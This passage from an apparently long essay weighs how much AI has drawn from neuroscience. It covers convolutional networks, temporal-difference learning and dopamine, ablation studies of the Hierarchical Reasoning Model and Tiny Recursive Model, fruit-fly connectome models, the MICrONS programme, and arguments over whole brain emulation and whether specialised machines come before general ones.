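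AlexNet kept only part of the algorithmic level of what Hubel and Wiesel found in the cat: detectors for local patterns, pooled over neighbouring positions and stacked in layers. It lacks spikes (the brief electrical pulses with which neurons signal), the brain's many types of cell, and the connections that run back from higher visual areas to lower ones. Its learning method came from mathematics and its objective from the labels. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* credits convolutional networks to signal processing and gradient-based optimisation (the family of methods that includes backpropagation) as well as to Hubel and Wiesel.

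Fifty years passed between Hubel and Wiesel's explanation and AlexNet. In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) suggest that delays like this happen because too few researchers are trained in both neuroscience and AI, and because funders support neuroscience mainly for its medical uses. These causes can explain only part of the delay. Fukushima had the basic architecture after 18 years, and the other 32 went largely on developing backpropagation, large collections of labelled images and cheap parallel processors. More neuroscientists would probably not have produced those sooner.

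### Reward learning came before the dopamine match

People often cite reinforcement learning as the second great gift of neuroscience to AI, but its central algorithm has a different history. The algorithm deals with rewards that arrive late. A chess player who wins on move 40 would like to know whether move 12 was any good, and waiting for the end of each game is a slow way to find out. Temporal-difference learning compares each prediction with the next one instead:

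δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the current situation and s′ is the one that follows. V is the learner's prediction of the total reward still to come, and r is any reward received in between. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The temporal-difference error, δ, is positive when things turn out better than predicted and negative when they turn out worse. The learner corrects its earlier prediction by adding αδ to V(s), where α scales the correction.

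Suppose a monkey sees a light, then hears a click, then gets some juice. Its prediction is 0.4 at the light and 0.8 at the click, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. No juice arrives between the light and the click, so r = 0. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.32, and the prediction at the light rises by half of that, from 0.4 to 0.56. The monkey has improved its prediction at the light before tasting any juice, because the prediction at the click was higher. Over many trials, the expectation of juice spreads back from the click to the light.

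Richard Sutton published the general method in 1988, after years of work with Andrew Barto on models of how animals learn. They drew on psychology, where experiments had shown that animals learn mainly when a reward surprises them. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link* also traces reinforcement learning to control theory and dynamic programming, a mathematical technique for planning a sequence of decisions. Sutton and Barto didn't get the equation from recordings of dopamine cells.

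Those recordings came from Wolfram Schultz's laboratory, which found that dopamine cells in a monkey's midbrain fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkey had learned that a light predicted the juice, the cells fired at the light and no longer reacted to the juice. If the experimenters then withheld the juice, firing dropped below its usual rate at the moment the juice should have come.

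Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out in 1997 that the temporal-difference error behaves the same way. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and nothing follows it. When the juice is a surprise, the earlier prediction is 0 and the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. When the monkey fully expects the juice, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. When the monkey expects juice and none comes, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. In this case engineering influenced neuroscience, because a nine-year-old idea from computer science gave neuroscientists an interpretation of their puzzling recordings.

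Advocates of neuroscience have given more than one account of this history. Zador, Escola and colleagues write that insights into both animal behaviour and neural activity directly inspired reinforcement learning. They are right about behaviour. Four years later, in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a review that grew out of a US National Science Foundation workshop, Zador, Fellous and colleagues acknowledged that Sutton and Barto had formalised the signal independently. Yet they include it in a list of advances and describe each as "a specific computational insight extracted from a specific neuroscience finding", which is wrong for temporal-difference learning.

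### Removing the brain-inspired part

Nobody can test whether convolutional networks would have been developed without the research on cats' vision. With a new system, researchers can remove the brain-inspired part and measure how much worse the system performs, which is called an ablation. Researchers have done this several times with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM).

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes HRM, a small network from Sapient Intelligence, a laboratory in Singapore. Its design draws on the finding that higher areas of the cortex integrate information over longer periods than lower areas do. HRM has a slow module, meant for abstract planning, and a fast module, meant for detailed work. The fast module updates several times while the slow one stays fixed. The slow module then updates once, using the result, and the fast module starts another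 round. After a few rounds, the model produces an answer. It can then feed its internal state back in and try to improve the answer, up to 16 times, and a learned signal determines when it stops.

HRM has 27 million weights, far fewer than a typical language model, and no prior training on text. Wang and colleagues trained it separately for each kind of puzzle on about 1,000 examples. For Sudoku and ARC-AGI, they created more examples from these by shuffling digits, rotating grids and swapping colours. HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with the 34.5% they list for OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high. On very hard Sudoku puzzles, it solved 55% after training on 1,000 puzzles, and they report near-perfect accuracy for a version trained on 3.8 million.

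Wang and colleagues offer a comparison with mice as further evidence. After training, activity in the slow module varied along about 90 independent dimensions and activity in the fast module along about 30. This ratio of roughly 3 to 1 is near the 2.25 to 1 ratio between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex, and the untrained network showed no such difference between modules. They admit that this evidence is only correlational, so the network's resemblance to the cortex may not be the reason it solves Sudoku.

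The ablations suggest that HRM's two-module design isn't the main reason for its performance. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, on puzzles kept off the internet. The testers then replaced the two modules with a transformer of the same size, the kind of network most language models use. They kept the rest of the training procedure the same and didn't tune the replacement, which came within about 5 percentage points of HRM. HRM does more computation with the same number of weights, which may explain part of that gap.

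The outer loop, in which the model revises its own answer, mattered much more. Allowing one revision during training raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from revising during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but limited to one when answering still beat a model trained with a single pass by more than 15 points.

Biology is still part of the explanation, because Wang and colleagues had biological reasons for the outer loop too. They compared it to feedback connections in the brain, and its training to the rhythms that regulate when the brain learns. But the outer loop made the most difference, and engineers already had that feature. ARC Prize notes that the Universal Transformer, an earlier design, combined a loop of this kind with a learned stopping rule.

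Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, later built a model without the biological rationale. In *Less is More* (2025), she argues that HRM's two internal states can be understood more simply, with one holding the current answer and the other holding the intermediate work. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps both states but updates them with a single two-layer network. She tested one version with attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to weigh how relevant the parts of its input are to each other, and another with fixed connections between grid positions instead.

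| Puzzles solved (%) | HRM, 27 million weights | TRM with attention, 7 million | TRM without attention, 5–19 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudoku | 55.0 | 74.7 | 87.4 |
| Hard mazes | 74.5 | 85.3 | 0.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (public set) | 40.3 | 44.6 | 29.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (public set) | 5.0 | 7.8 | 2.4 |

The version with attention beat HRM on all four tests with about a quarter of the weights. Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried putting some of HRM's features back. Using two separate networks instead of one lowered accuracy on Sudoku from 87.4% to 82.4%. The learning rule had a larger effect. Exact backpropagation through a loop traces the error back through every step, but HRM corrects only the last step of each module. This shortcut saves memory, and Wang and colleagues also defended it as closer to what a brain could do. When Jolicoeur-Martineau gave TRM the same shortcut, its accuracy dropped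 to 56.5%, almost exactly HRM's level. On this test at least, the more biologically plausible learning rule seems to have reduced accuracy more than any other choice in HRM's design.

Both models are also narrower than a score on a test of general reasoning might suggest. When HRM answers an ARC-AGI puzzle, it receives only the grid to be transformed and a code that identifies the puzzle, not the worked examples. It must have learned in training which rule goes with which code, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose code is new to it. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM depends on the code in the same way, and scored zero when the right code was replaced with a blank or random one. Most of HRM's ability came from practice on the particular puzzles it would face in the test. When ARC Prize trained it on only those puzzles, leaving out 560 others, it still scored 31%, compared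 with 41% for the full training set.

Later work has mostly supported ARC Prize's findings. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) repeats the claim that the two-module structure is not the core of HRM's success, though it relies on the earlier ablations. Rodrigues and Kang (2026) provide new evidence in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, where they compared HRM with four other networks on Sudoku. The networks that repeatedly revised an answer improved over 16 steps, while the others stayed at more than 30 wrong cells per puzzle. A looped transformer with only one internal state solved slightly more puzzles than HRM.

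Rodrigues and Kang then interfered with HRM's two states as it ran. On Sudoku, the slow module's state held the developing solution, and freezing the fast module's state made almost no difference. On mazes, the fast module's state held the path for most of the calculation. When they replaced it with the state from a different maze, the share of valid paths fell by 43 to 56 percentage points. Replacing the slow module's state did little until the final step. So the planner and worker roles that Wang and colleagues took from the cortex don't describe what the modules do across tasks.

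The best evidence on the other side comes from Sapient itself. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a billion weights and the same fast and slow modules. They compared it with models trained using about the same amount of computing. On DROP, a test of reading comprehension that often requires arithmetic, it scored 82.2%, while a looped transformer scored 76.2% and an ordinary transformer three times its size scored 77.0%. A version of TRM with a billion weights became unstable in training. At 0.6 billion weights, TRM and HRM scored about the same on several tests, but HRM needed half the computing.

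These results suggest that separate fast and slow modules may help a large language model more than a small puzzle solver. However, the figures come from the developer, and much of the model's improvement had other causes. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, an ordinary transformer scored 40.6%. A different training objective and a change in how the model reads the question raised that to 53.2%, and switching to HRM's architecture then raised it to 60.7%. This version of HRM also traces errors back through up to five steps, so it partly departs from the shortcut that performed badly in Jolicoeur-Martineau's test.

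### How much AI owes to neuroscience

The record so far is mixed, and both sides of a long-running argument can cite it. Hassabis and colleagues gave two reasons to study the brain. It is a source of new algorithms and architectures, independent of the mathematical methods that have dominated AI. It can also validate existing algorithms, because finding that the brain uses one is a reason to think it belongs in a general intelligence. Temporal-difference learning is a good example of this validation, but a poor example of the brain as a source of new algorithms.

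Zador, Escola and colleagues argue that most of the work of building general AI lies in matching what a mouse can do, and that the remaining step to human intelligence would be much smaller. They reason that animals have had more than 500 million years to evolve perception and movement, while abstract thought is very recent. They propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to behave just like the real one, so an artificial beaver would have to build a dam.

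Language models now pass medical licensing exams without having first learned to move around, so events since 2022 have contradicted the order this argument implies. The other half of the argument has held up better, and Zador, Fellous and colleagues focus on it in their 2026 review. They write that no robot can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen, that AI systems generally stop learning when training ends, and that these systems use far too much energy and data. They doubt that larger versions of current models will solve these problems.

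For each problem, they name something the brain does differently. Their most concrete proposal concerns memory. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores individual events after one or two exposures, while the cortex learns slowly from many events. During sleep, the hippocampus replays what it has stored so the cortex can absorb it gradually without losing older knowledge. A similar arrangement in a machine might fill the gap Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5's memory.

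By contrast, Samuel Gershman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, concludes in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024) that AI researchers were only loosely inspired by the brain and that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. One of his reasons is that researchers can't find a principle in a brain recording without a theory of which features matter, and that theory often comes from engineering. Schultz's dopamine recordings fit this account well.

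Gershman also argues that the structure of a problem constrains its solution more than the brain does. Convolutional networks are an example. A cat in the left half of a photograph is still a cat if it moves to the right half, so a detector that is useful in one place will be useful everywhere. An engineer who had never heard of Hubel and Wiesel could use this fact to design a network that applies the same weights at every position. On this view, brains and machines resemble each other because they face the same problem, so engineers did not have to copy the brain.

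The argument is strong as a claim about what was possible, but weaker as an account of what happened. Fukushima did start from findings about the cat's brain, and a solution that looks obvious afterwards may have been hard to find. Credit is also difficult to assign for replay, in which a program stores past moves and learns from them again later. In 2015 DeepMind described a program that learned to play Atari games partly this way, and its designers called the mechanism biologically inspired. But Long-Ji Lin had used the same technique in 1992 to get more out of limited experience. The origin of attention in transformers is also disputed. Zador, Fellous and colleagues say that it draws on a principle of the cortex, while *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link* denies that anyone derived it from brain circuits.

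The two sides disagree more about the past than about the future. Gershman's argument works best where engineers can state the structure of a problem, as they could for recognising objects. Nobody can state as clearly what it takes to keep learning for decades without forgetting, so the brain may still be the best available guide to that problem. The machine-learning researcher Zhi-Hua Zhou takes a position between the two in *Inspired, but not mimicking*, a published conversation. He thinks turning neuroscience directly into effective algorithms is very hard and often brings only marginal gains. In his view, neuroscience can suggest which problems to attack, but mathematics and engineering have to supply the method.

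If Zhou is right, a finding about the brain does not settle most of a machine's design. Engineers would choose the rest to suit their current task, which tends to favour specialised systems.

### What neuromorphic chips add

Neuromorphic chips are inspired by the brain at Marr's lowest level, which the systems above do not use. An ordinary computer has a von Neumann architecture, which separates memory from the processor, and it uses much of its energy moving data between them. Zador, Escola and colleagues point out that John von Neumann drew on the little that was known about the brain in the 1940s. A neuromorphic chip puts memory next to the circuits that use it. In many of these chips, the circuits also communicate by spikes, so a circuit with no signal to send uses very little power.

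The brain shows how much energy this might save. It runs on about 20 watts, and a typical cell in the cortex may fire less than once a second. Zador, Escola and colleagues put the energy needed to train GPT-3 at more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a brain for about 5,700 years. The gap is very large, though the comparison is a little unfair, because millions of people can use a model after a single training run and evolution did some of the brain's training in advance. Zador and colleagues also cite hardware on which spike-based computation was orders of magnitude faster and more efficient than conventional computation.

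*The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning, argues that conventional hardware will eventually limit learning rules that depend on spikes, and that neuromorphic chips could run them with less energy. It adds that progress on these rules also depends on discoveries neuroscientists have yet to make.

Running a program on a neuromorphic chip doesn't make it more general. A program that recognises only spoken commands will still do only that, though it might run for months on a small battery. An ordinary computer can simulate the same spiking network and get the same answers, but more slowly and using more energy. More efficient computing could help by letting researchers train larger models or put them into robots that can't carry a heavy power supply. Whether those models turned out narrow or general would still depend on their algorithms, objectives and training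 data.

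## Why partial knowledge of the brain yields specialised machines first

The usual reason for the narrow-first claim, that neuroscientists understand the brain part by part, is only the start of an argument. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. The brain has many functions, and researchers can observe and model some of them much more easily than others.
2. Sensory functions, such as detecting motion, are among the easiest.
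3. A model of one function can already do a useful task.
4. Specialised tasks are easier to score, fund and sell than general ability.
5. A general system also needs the hard functions, and all the functions have to work together.

If the premises are true, brain-inspired research should yield specialised machines while the knowledge required for a general one is still incomplete.

The senses are easy to study because the experimenter controls the input. Hubel and Wiesel could show a cat a bar at a chosen angle and see which cells fired. Nobody can present a plan or an intention in the same way. Sensory tasks also have right answers that are easy to state, such as whether an object is moving left. An engineer who copies a sensory circuit therefore knows what to train it on and how to tell whether it works.

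The premise about funding and sales has less to do with the brain. A buyer can test a postcode reader on postcodes, but for a long time nobody could say what a partly finished general intelligence would be useful for. Language models have weakened this premise. Companies now offer broad systems to hundreds of millions of users, and developers score them on large collections of tests. Investors no longer avoid broad systems, though a small laboratory with a model of one brain circuit may still find a specialised product easier to fund.

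### A toy model

Suppose general intelligence consists of ten functions, and researchers have a 70% chance of understanding each one by some date, regardless of whether they understand the others. The probability that a product needing three particular functions is possible by then is 0.7³, or about 0.34. For a system that needs all ten, it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates about the real brain.

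| Assumptions | Product that needs three particular functions | System that needs all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent functions, each with a 70% chance | 34% | 3% |
| Six easy functions at 90% and four hard ones at 30%, with a product that uses only easy ones | 73% | 0.4% |
| One principle behind all ten, with a 70% chance of finding it | 70% | 70% |
| A 20% chance that there is one principle, and otherwise ten independent functions | 41% | 16% |
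| Ten independent functions, but engineers can do without any two of them | 97% | 38% |

This result depends on the assumption of independence. If one principle explained all ten functions, as some researchers believe is roughly true of the cortex, the two probabilities would be the same. Even a 20% chance of such a principle raises the probability of the general system from 3% to 16%, while the probability of the product rises much less.

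In this model, the general system can never become possible before the product, because it needs the same three functions and seven more. The assumptions therefore affect only the size of the gap. Differences in difficulty widen it. Substitutes from ordinary engineering help both machines, but they take the general system from very unlikely to fairly likely. Engineers routinely use such substitutes, as they did for AlexNet's learning method.

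The model also leaves out integration. Ten working functions might not form a general system if nobody knew how to connect them, so even 3% could be too high under the model's assumptions.

### Motion vision in the fruit fly

The best-developed model of a single brain function supports most of the premises. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the circuits that a fruit fly uses to detect motion. They started from electron-microscope maps of small pieces of the optic lobe, the region behind each eye. The lobe is organised as a honeycomb of columns, each with nearly the same set of cells, so the researchers could copy the local wiring across 721 columns. The network had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

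A wiring map gives the number of synapses between two cells, but not the strength of each synapse or how quickly a cell reacts. Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that cells of the same type share these properties, which left 734 unknown numbers. Without the map there would have been well over a million. To find these numbers, they used backpropagation to train the network to estimate the speed and direction of motion in each part of a scene, using clips from an animated film. A small second network converted the cells' activity into these estimates. Its input covered only one instant at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself.

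The researchers trained 50 versions of the model without using any recordings from real flies, then compared the best ones with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Some cells in the fly's visual system respond more strongly when a spot gets brighter and others when it gets darker. The median prediction was right for all 32 cell types whose preference biologists had already established. The models also identified T4 and T5, the two families of cells that detect motion.

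The model needed both the wiring and training on the task. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept the wiring but set the unknown numbers at random, the model still predicted which cells prefer light or dark, but it predicted the direction of motion badly. When they kept the training but gave the model only a list of which cell types connect to which, it predicted activity poorly. This supports the premise that some functions are much easier to model than others. Researchers know what a motion detector is for, so they can train a model of one, but they have no comparable task for training a model of a region whose function is unknown.

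A densely wired circuit will also be harder to model from a map unless the map shows how strong its connections are. In a simulation with artificial networks that read handwritten digits, Lappalainen and colleagues tried to predict each unit's activity using only which units were connected. The median correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. Adding rough estimates of the connection strengths raised it above 0.9 in every case.

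Other studies of the fly's eye also cover one function at a time. *A Connectome Based Hexagonal Lattice Convolutional Network Model* (2018) describes an earlier network, built from the fly's wiring, that learned to track objects in natural video. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used the wiring to predict that six other cell types help the fly see shapes.

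It is less clear that a model of one function makes a useful machine. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) trained ordinary convolutional networks to estimate motion in the same film and compared them with the ten fly models ranked best on the task. Compared with a program that always answers "nothing is moving", the fly models reduced error by about 6% on average, convolutional networks of the same size by 9%, and much larger ones by 15%.

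Dhawan calls the comparison descriptive because nobody kept a reliable record of which clips the fly models had trained on. Those clips seem likely to have included some of the test clips, which would probably have made the fly models look better than they are. The fly models' one advantage was that reversing the direction they reported took a disturbance about twice as large as for convolutional networks of the same size, although larger convolutional networks were nearly as resistant.

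An engineer who wanted a motion detector would therefore have little reason to choose the one copied from a fly. The model is narrow and it works, but it is mainly useful to neuroscientists. It also misses some of what the real circuit does. Flies turn when they see a certain still pattern of light and dark stripes. Dhawan tested 50 models on two versions of this pattern and found that only 3 responded correctly to each version, and none responded correctly to both.

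### A whole brain, tested on two behaviours

A model of an entire brain may be an exception to the narrow-first claim. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled the adult fly brain with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the total, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. All the neurons follow this rule and differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other cells. The model's only adjustable number is the effect per synapse, and it required no training.

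Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's sugar-tasting cells and watched which other cells became active. A motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube, fired in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, the neuron fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. The model also predicted that a group of taste cells that biologists had linked with attraction to salt would inhibit feeding, and experiments with live flies confirmed this.

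In a larger test, the researchers used light to activate 106 types of cell in live flies. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and 10 of them did. It had predicted no response from the other 95, but 4 of them caused one. The model was therefore 95% accurate, though always predicting no response would have been 87% accurate. Across all 164 predictions the researchers could check, the model was right 91% of the time, or 84% excluding this larger test.

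These results are impressive for a simple model, but they cover parts of just two behaviours, feeding and cleaning the antennae. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so switching on an inhibitory cell alone has no effect. The model also leaves out hunger and other internal states, electrical junctions between cells, and neuropeptides, the small proteins that neurons use to influence one another more slowly. Its connections never change, so it can't learn. A model can therefore include a whole brain and still do only a few of the things the brain does, so attempts at whole brain emulation can be narrow even if the finished emulation isn't.

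A brain model also needs a body before it can act. Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues published a physics simulation of the fly's whole body in 2025, but separately trained artificial networks control its walking and flight. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) cites two models that make more use of the fly's own wiring. One joins the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, and produces sensorimotor behaviour without training. The other is a network wired like the whole brain, and it can learn cognitive tasks designed by people.

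Many large networks can learn many tasks, whatever their wiring. When a network with the fly's wiring learns human-designed tasks, the wiring explains the result only if the network does better than a randomly rewired one of the same size. If it does, the result could be evidence against the narrow-first claim, since no fly has needed to do those tasks.

### A programme that aimed at machine learning

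Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS) is a useful test because its goal was better AI. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the roughly $100 million programme in 2016. IARPA paid research teams to map a piece of mouse cortex, record its activity, work out the algorithms it uses, and build those into machine-learning systems. It hoped these systems could learn from few examples, as animals do.

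The teams published their main results in 2025. They had recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched videos, and then mapped the wiring of the same tissue. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the map as the largest dense reconstruction of mouse brain so far. It covers a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons.

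The MICrONS programme did less for machine learning. One group trained an image classifier to represent pictures somewhat as a mouse's visual cortex does, which made the classifier more resistant to noise. Another built a network that predicts how mouse visual cortex will respond to new videos. Neither system is a new general learning algorithm, and no such algorithm from the programme appears to have come into wide use.

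This outcome fits well with the premises about what is easy to study. A programme meant to uncover the cortex's general methods focused on vision, and it produced a very good map and some specialised models. The outcome fits less well with the premise that a model of one function soon does useful work. Nine years of research produced valuable tools for neuroscience, but no specialised product that competes with ordinary AI.

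### From worm to human

Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the state of brain emulation in five animals. They call a model a "simulation" if it gives the same outputs as a brain, and an "emulation" if it also produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer very well. If asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either remember or report that it didn't.

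| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | What models do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, from several individuals | Crawl towards a chemical |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | Hold position in a current, steady the eyes |
| Adult fruit fly | More than 125,000 | Complete | Detect motion, reproduce feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | 70 to 100 million | About 0.2% of the brain | Reproduce some activity in pieces of cortex |
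| Human | About 86 billion | Less than a millionth of the brain | Run very large networks of simplified cells as feasibility tests |

Research on the worm C. elegans shows how long it can take to get from a wiring diagram to a model of the whole animal. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986. One of the most complete models, BAAIWorm, appeared in 2024 and includes 136 of the worm's about 300 neurons, 96 muscles and a simulated body in fluid. It reproduces the zigzag path a worm takes towards an attractive chemical, but its developers could check only five of its neurons against direct electrical recordings. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can simulate basic crawling but not the worm's learning or its response to temperature.

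One problem is that the wiring map leaves out much of what matters. When researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the effects on the others, covering 23,433 pairs, the signals often took routes that the map didn't predict. Neuropeptides carried many of them outside the synapses, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that no simulation of the worm includes these molecules. As many as 40% to 50% of the connections can also differ between two worms of the same age.

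Some modellers train a network directly on recorded activity instead of simulating the biology. One such model used recordings from 284 worms and could predict their neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Its developers estimated that predicting about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. The worm may be an unusually hard case for its size, because it relies heavily on signals outside the synapses, such as neuropeptides, and most of its neurons don't fire spikes. But larger animals also use neuropeptides and have many more cells.

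The clearest working example of the narrow-first claim is a robot that uses one function of the zebrafish brain to do one task. Researchers recorded about 3,000 neurons to find out how a larval zebrafish holds its position when the scene around it moves. They turned the circuit into a simple network and put it in a simulated body with seven segments and two cameras for eyes. Then they built a physical robot, which held its position in moving water by sight alone.

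Zanichelli and colleagues see a growing gap between how much of the brain researchers can map and how much of its activity they can record. Researchers can preserve, slice and image a dead brain, so in principle they could map a whole mouse brain with enough money and time. But recording neural activity requires a living animal. Current methods reach about a million neurons in a mouse, or around 1% of its brain, and physical limits may prevent anyone from recording every neuron. Microscopes can reach the outer cortex, but deeper regions are much less accessible.

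They therefore recommend first studying small animals in great detail to learn how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure, then applying what is learned to mammals. This plan would produce working models of many small circuits long before it produced a model of a mammalian brain.

### Whether a brain can be copied without being understood

Nick Bostrom made a related argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), that an attempt to emulate a whole brain might produce neuromorphic AI instead. The work would reveal how parts of the brain compute, and AI developers could use those discoveries before anyone had a complete emulation. Participants in a workshop linked to the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, had discussed the same possibility. Daniel Eth argued in 2017 that which comes first depends partly on instruments. He thought that emulation would probably require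 probes small enough to measure activity inside neurons, so better probes would make emulation more likely to come before neuromorphic AI.

Bostrom argues that the spillover from emulation research will be AI, but not that the AI will be narrow. A few well-chosen principles of the brain might be enough for a general system. He also assumes that people will come to understand the brain while they try to copy it, but some writers think they won't need to understand it to copy it.

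The economist Robin Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* (2016) that people could emulate a brain without knowing how its cells together produce thought. He thinks they would need a detailed scan of the brain, a good model of how each type of brain cell turns its inputs into outputs, and a fast enough computer. Similarly, someone can run an old computer game on a new machine by imitating the old machine's chips, without reading the game's code. If Hanson is right, emulation research could reach a general system while producing few reusable ideas about intelligence on the way.

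Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work and how to make it safe, thinks this route is very unlikely to succeed. He agrees with Hanson that the first step is to map the human brain's wiring, but disagrees about what to do with the map. Byrnes argues that a modeller who doesn't know what a circuit is for can't tell which details of its cells matter, or find out what is missing if the simulation behaves wrongly.

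One of his examples concerns the neurons that release the hormone oxytocin when a mother suckles her young. They fire together in a burst every few minutes, which makes the milk flow. The bursts can be described from the outside in one sentence, and researchers knew exactly which behaviour they wanted to explain. The cells are also unusually easy to reach. Yet it took decades to build a model that produced the bursts from the properties of single cells. The cells turned out to release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that textbooks describe as a neuron's inputs.

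Another example is taste aversion. Animals avoid a food if they become ill a few hours after eating it, but not if they become ill within minutes. The cause seems to be chemical changes that begin in certain neurons after a new taste and fade after three to eight hours. A researcher who tested such a neuron for a few seconds at a time would see it behave inconsistently and not know why. Neurons also come in many strange varieties, so Byrnes suspects that describing each type of part is about as much work as describing each circuit.

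The fly models give some support to both Hanson and Byrnes. Shiu and colleagues got surprisingly far with a wiring map and one crude rule for every neuron, without a theory of how flies decide to eat, which is close to what Hanson has in mind. But they already knew which behaviours to look for, and some of the model's mistakes involved the kind of detail Byrnes worries about. For example, one cell type it got badly wrong seems to work through neuropeptides. Lappalainen and colleagues couldn't predict the direction of motion from the wiring until they also specified in the model what the circuit was for.

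On balance the evidence favours Byrnes, at least for the next few years. Nobody has copied even a worm's brain well enough to reproduce all its behaviour, and the most successful models have used knowledge of what a circuit does. If that continues, people will understand many parts of the brain before they can emulate a whole brain. Engineers will then be able to use that understanding, as the narrow-first claim requires. But the claim also depends on what they build with it, and Byrnes expects that reverse engineering could lead quite directly to a general learning system.

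### When a component goes into a broad system

The five premises leave out the possibility that engineers will add a function recovered from the brain to a system that is already broad. Some people worried about AI risks cited this possibility in 2026 as a reason to oppose research on whole brain emulation.

A brain emulation has to get many things right, including the wiring, the behaviour of each cell type, the slow chemical signals and the rules by which connections change. Researchers can make partial progress on each of these, and some are far harder than others. They are likely to learn something useful about some of them before they have solved them all, so partial emulations, and the tools to make more, should exist well before the first whole one.

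A partial emulation in this sense may not look or behave like a brain. It could be an accurate long-term model of a single neuron, or the rule by which some region stores memories. AI developers are good at finding uses for such things, and they already have systems that can read, write and program. They could add the memory rule to a language model instead of selling it as a product that only stores memories.

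The toy model gives a very different answer if existing AI already supplies nine of the ten functions and only long-term memory is missing. Brain research then has a 70% chance of completing the system, because it has to deliver only one function. Products that need only functions from the other nine don't have to wait for brain research, so its first important result could be the component that completes a general system.

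For example, GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. A module that only stored memories would be narrow by itself, but it could fill the model's worst gap. Newer models differ from GPT-5, but a narrow module could do the same for any broad system with one serious weakness.

Gaps in an emulation can lead to the same result. When researchers can't measure something, they often let training supply it, as Lappalainen and colleagues did for their 734 unknown numbers. But training a model to work is much easier than training it to work for the same reasons as a brain. This difference is harmless in a model of a fly's motion detector, but critics of emulation research argue that in a model of human thought, each gap filled by training would make the model less like the person and more like an ordinary AI system with some human parts.

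One good objection to the argument is that brain research has so far given AI few components that made a large difference. Supporters of the argument can answer that neuroscience hasn't progressed far enough yet. This may be true, but they could give the same answer if neuroscience were never going to provide such components. Another objection is that a component may be difficult to attach to an AI system. The hippocampus stores memories in the form that the rest of the brain uses, and a language model represents its knowledge differently. Engineers might have to change the mechanism so much that little of the biology remained.

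The replies make a sudden jump to general AI from one borrowed component less likely, but they don't restore the narrow-first claim in its original form. In the 1990s, an engineer with a model of one brain function had to build a specialised machine around it, because there was no broad system to add it to. Today the engineer can do either. A robot that has to hold its position in a river on a small battery might still use the zebrafish circuit alone, but a working model of how the hippocampus stores a new event after one exposure would be far more useful inside a language model than on its own.

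## How a single learning rule in the cortex could remove the intermediate stage

The argument from parts assumes that a general machine needs many separate discoveries about the brain. Some researchers think one large discovery might be enough. They believe that the neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex, uses much the same method to learn to see, speak and plan. If they are right, whoever finds that method will have the main part of a general learner all at once. In the toy model, this means one principle explains all ten functions, and the specialised product no longer arrives before the general one.

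### Mountcastle's repeated circuit

In the 1950s the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle recorded from single neurons in the touch area of the cortex in cats and monkeys. When he pushed an electrode straight down through the layers, the neurons along its path tended to respond to the same kind of touch on the same area of skin. He concluded that the cortex consists of narrow vertical columns. Many anatomists didn't believe him, because they were used to dividing the cortex into horizontal layers.

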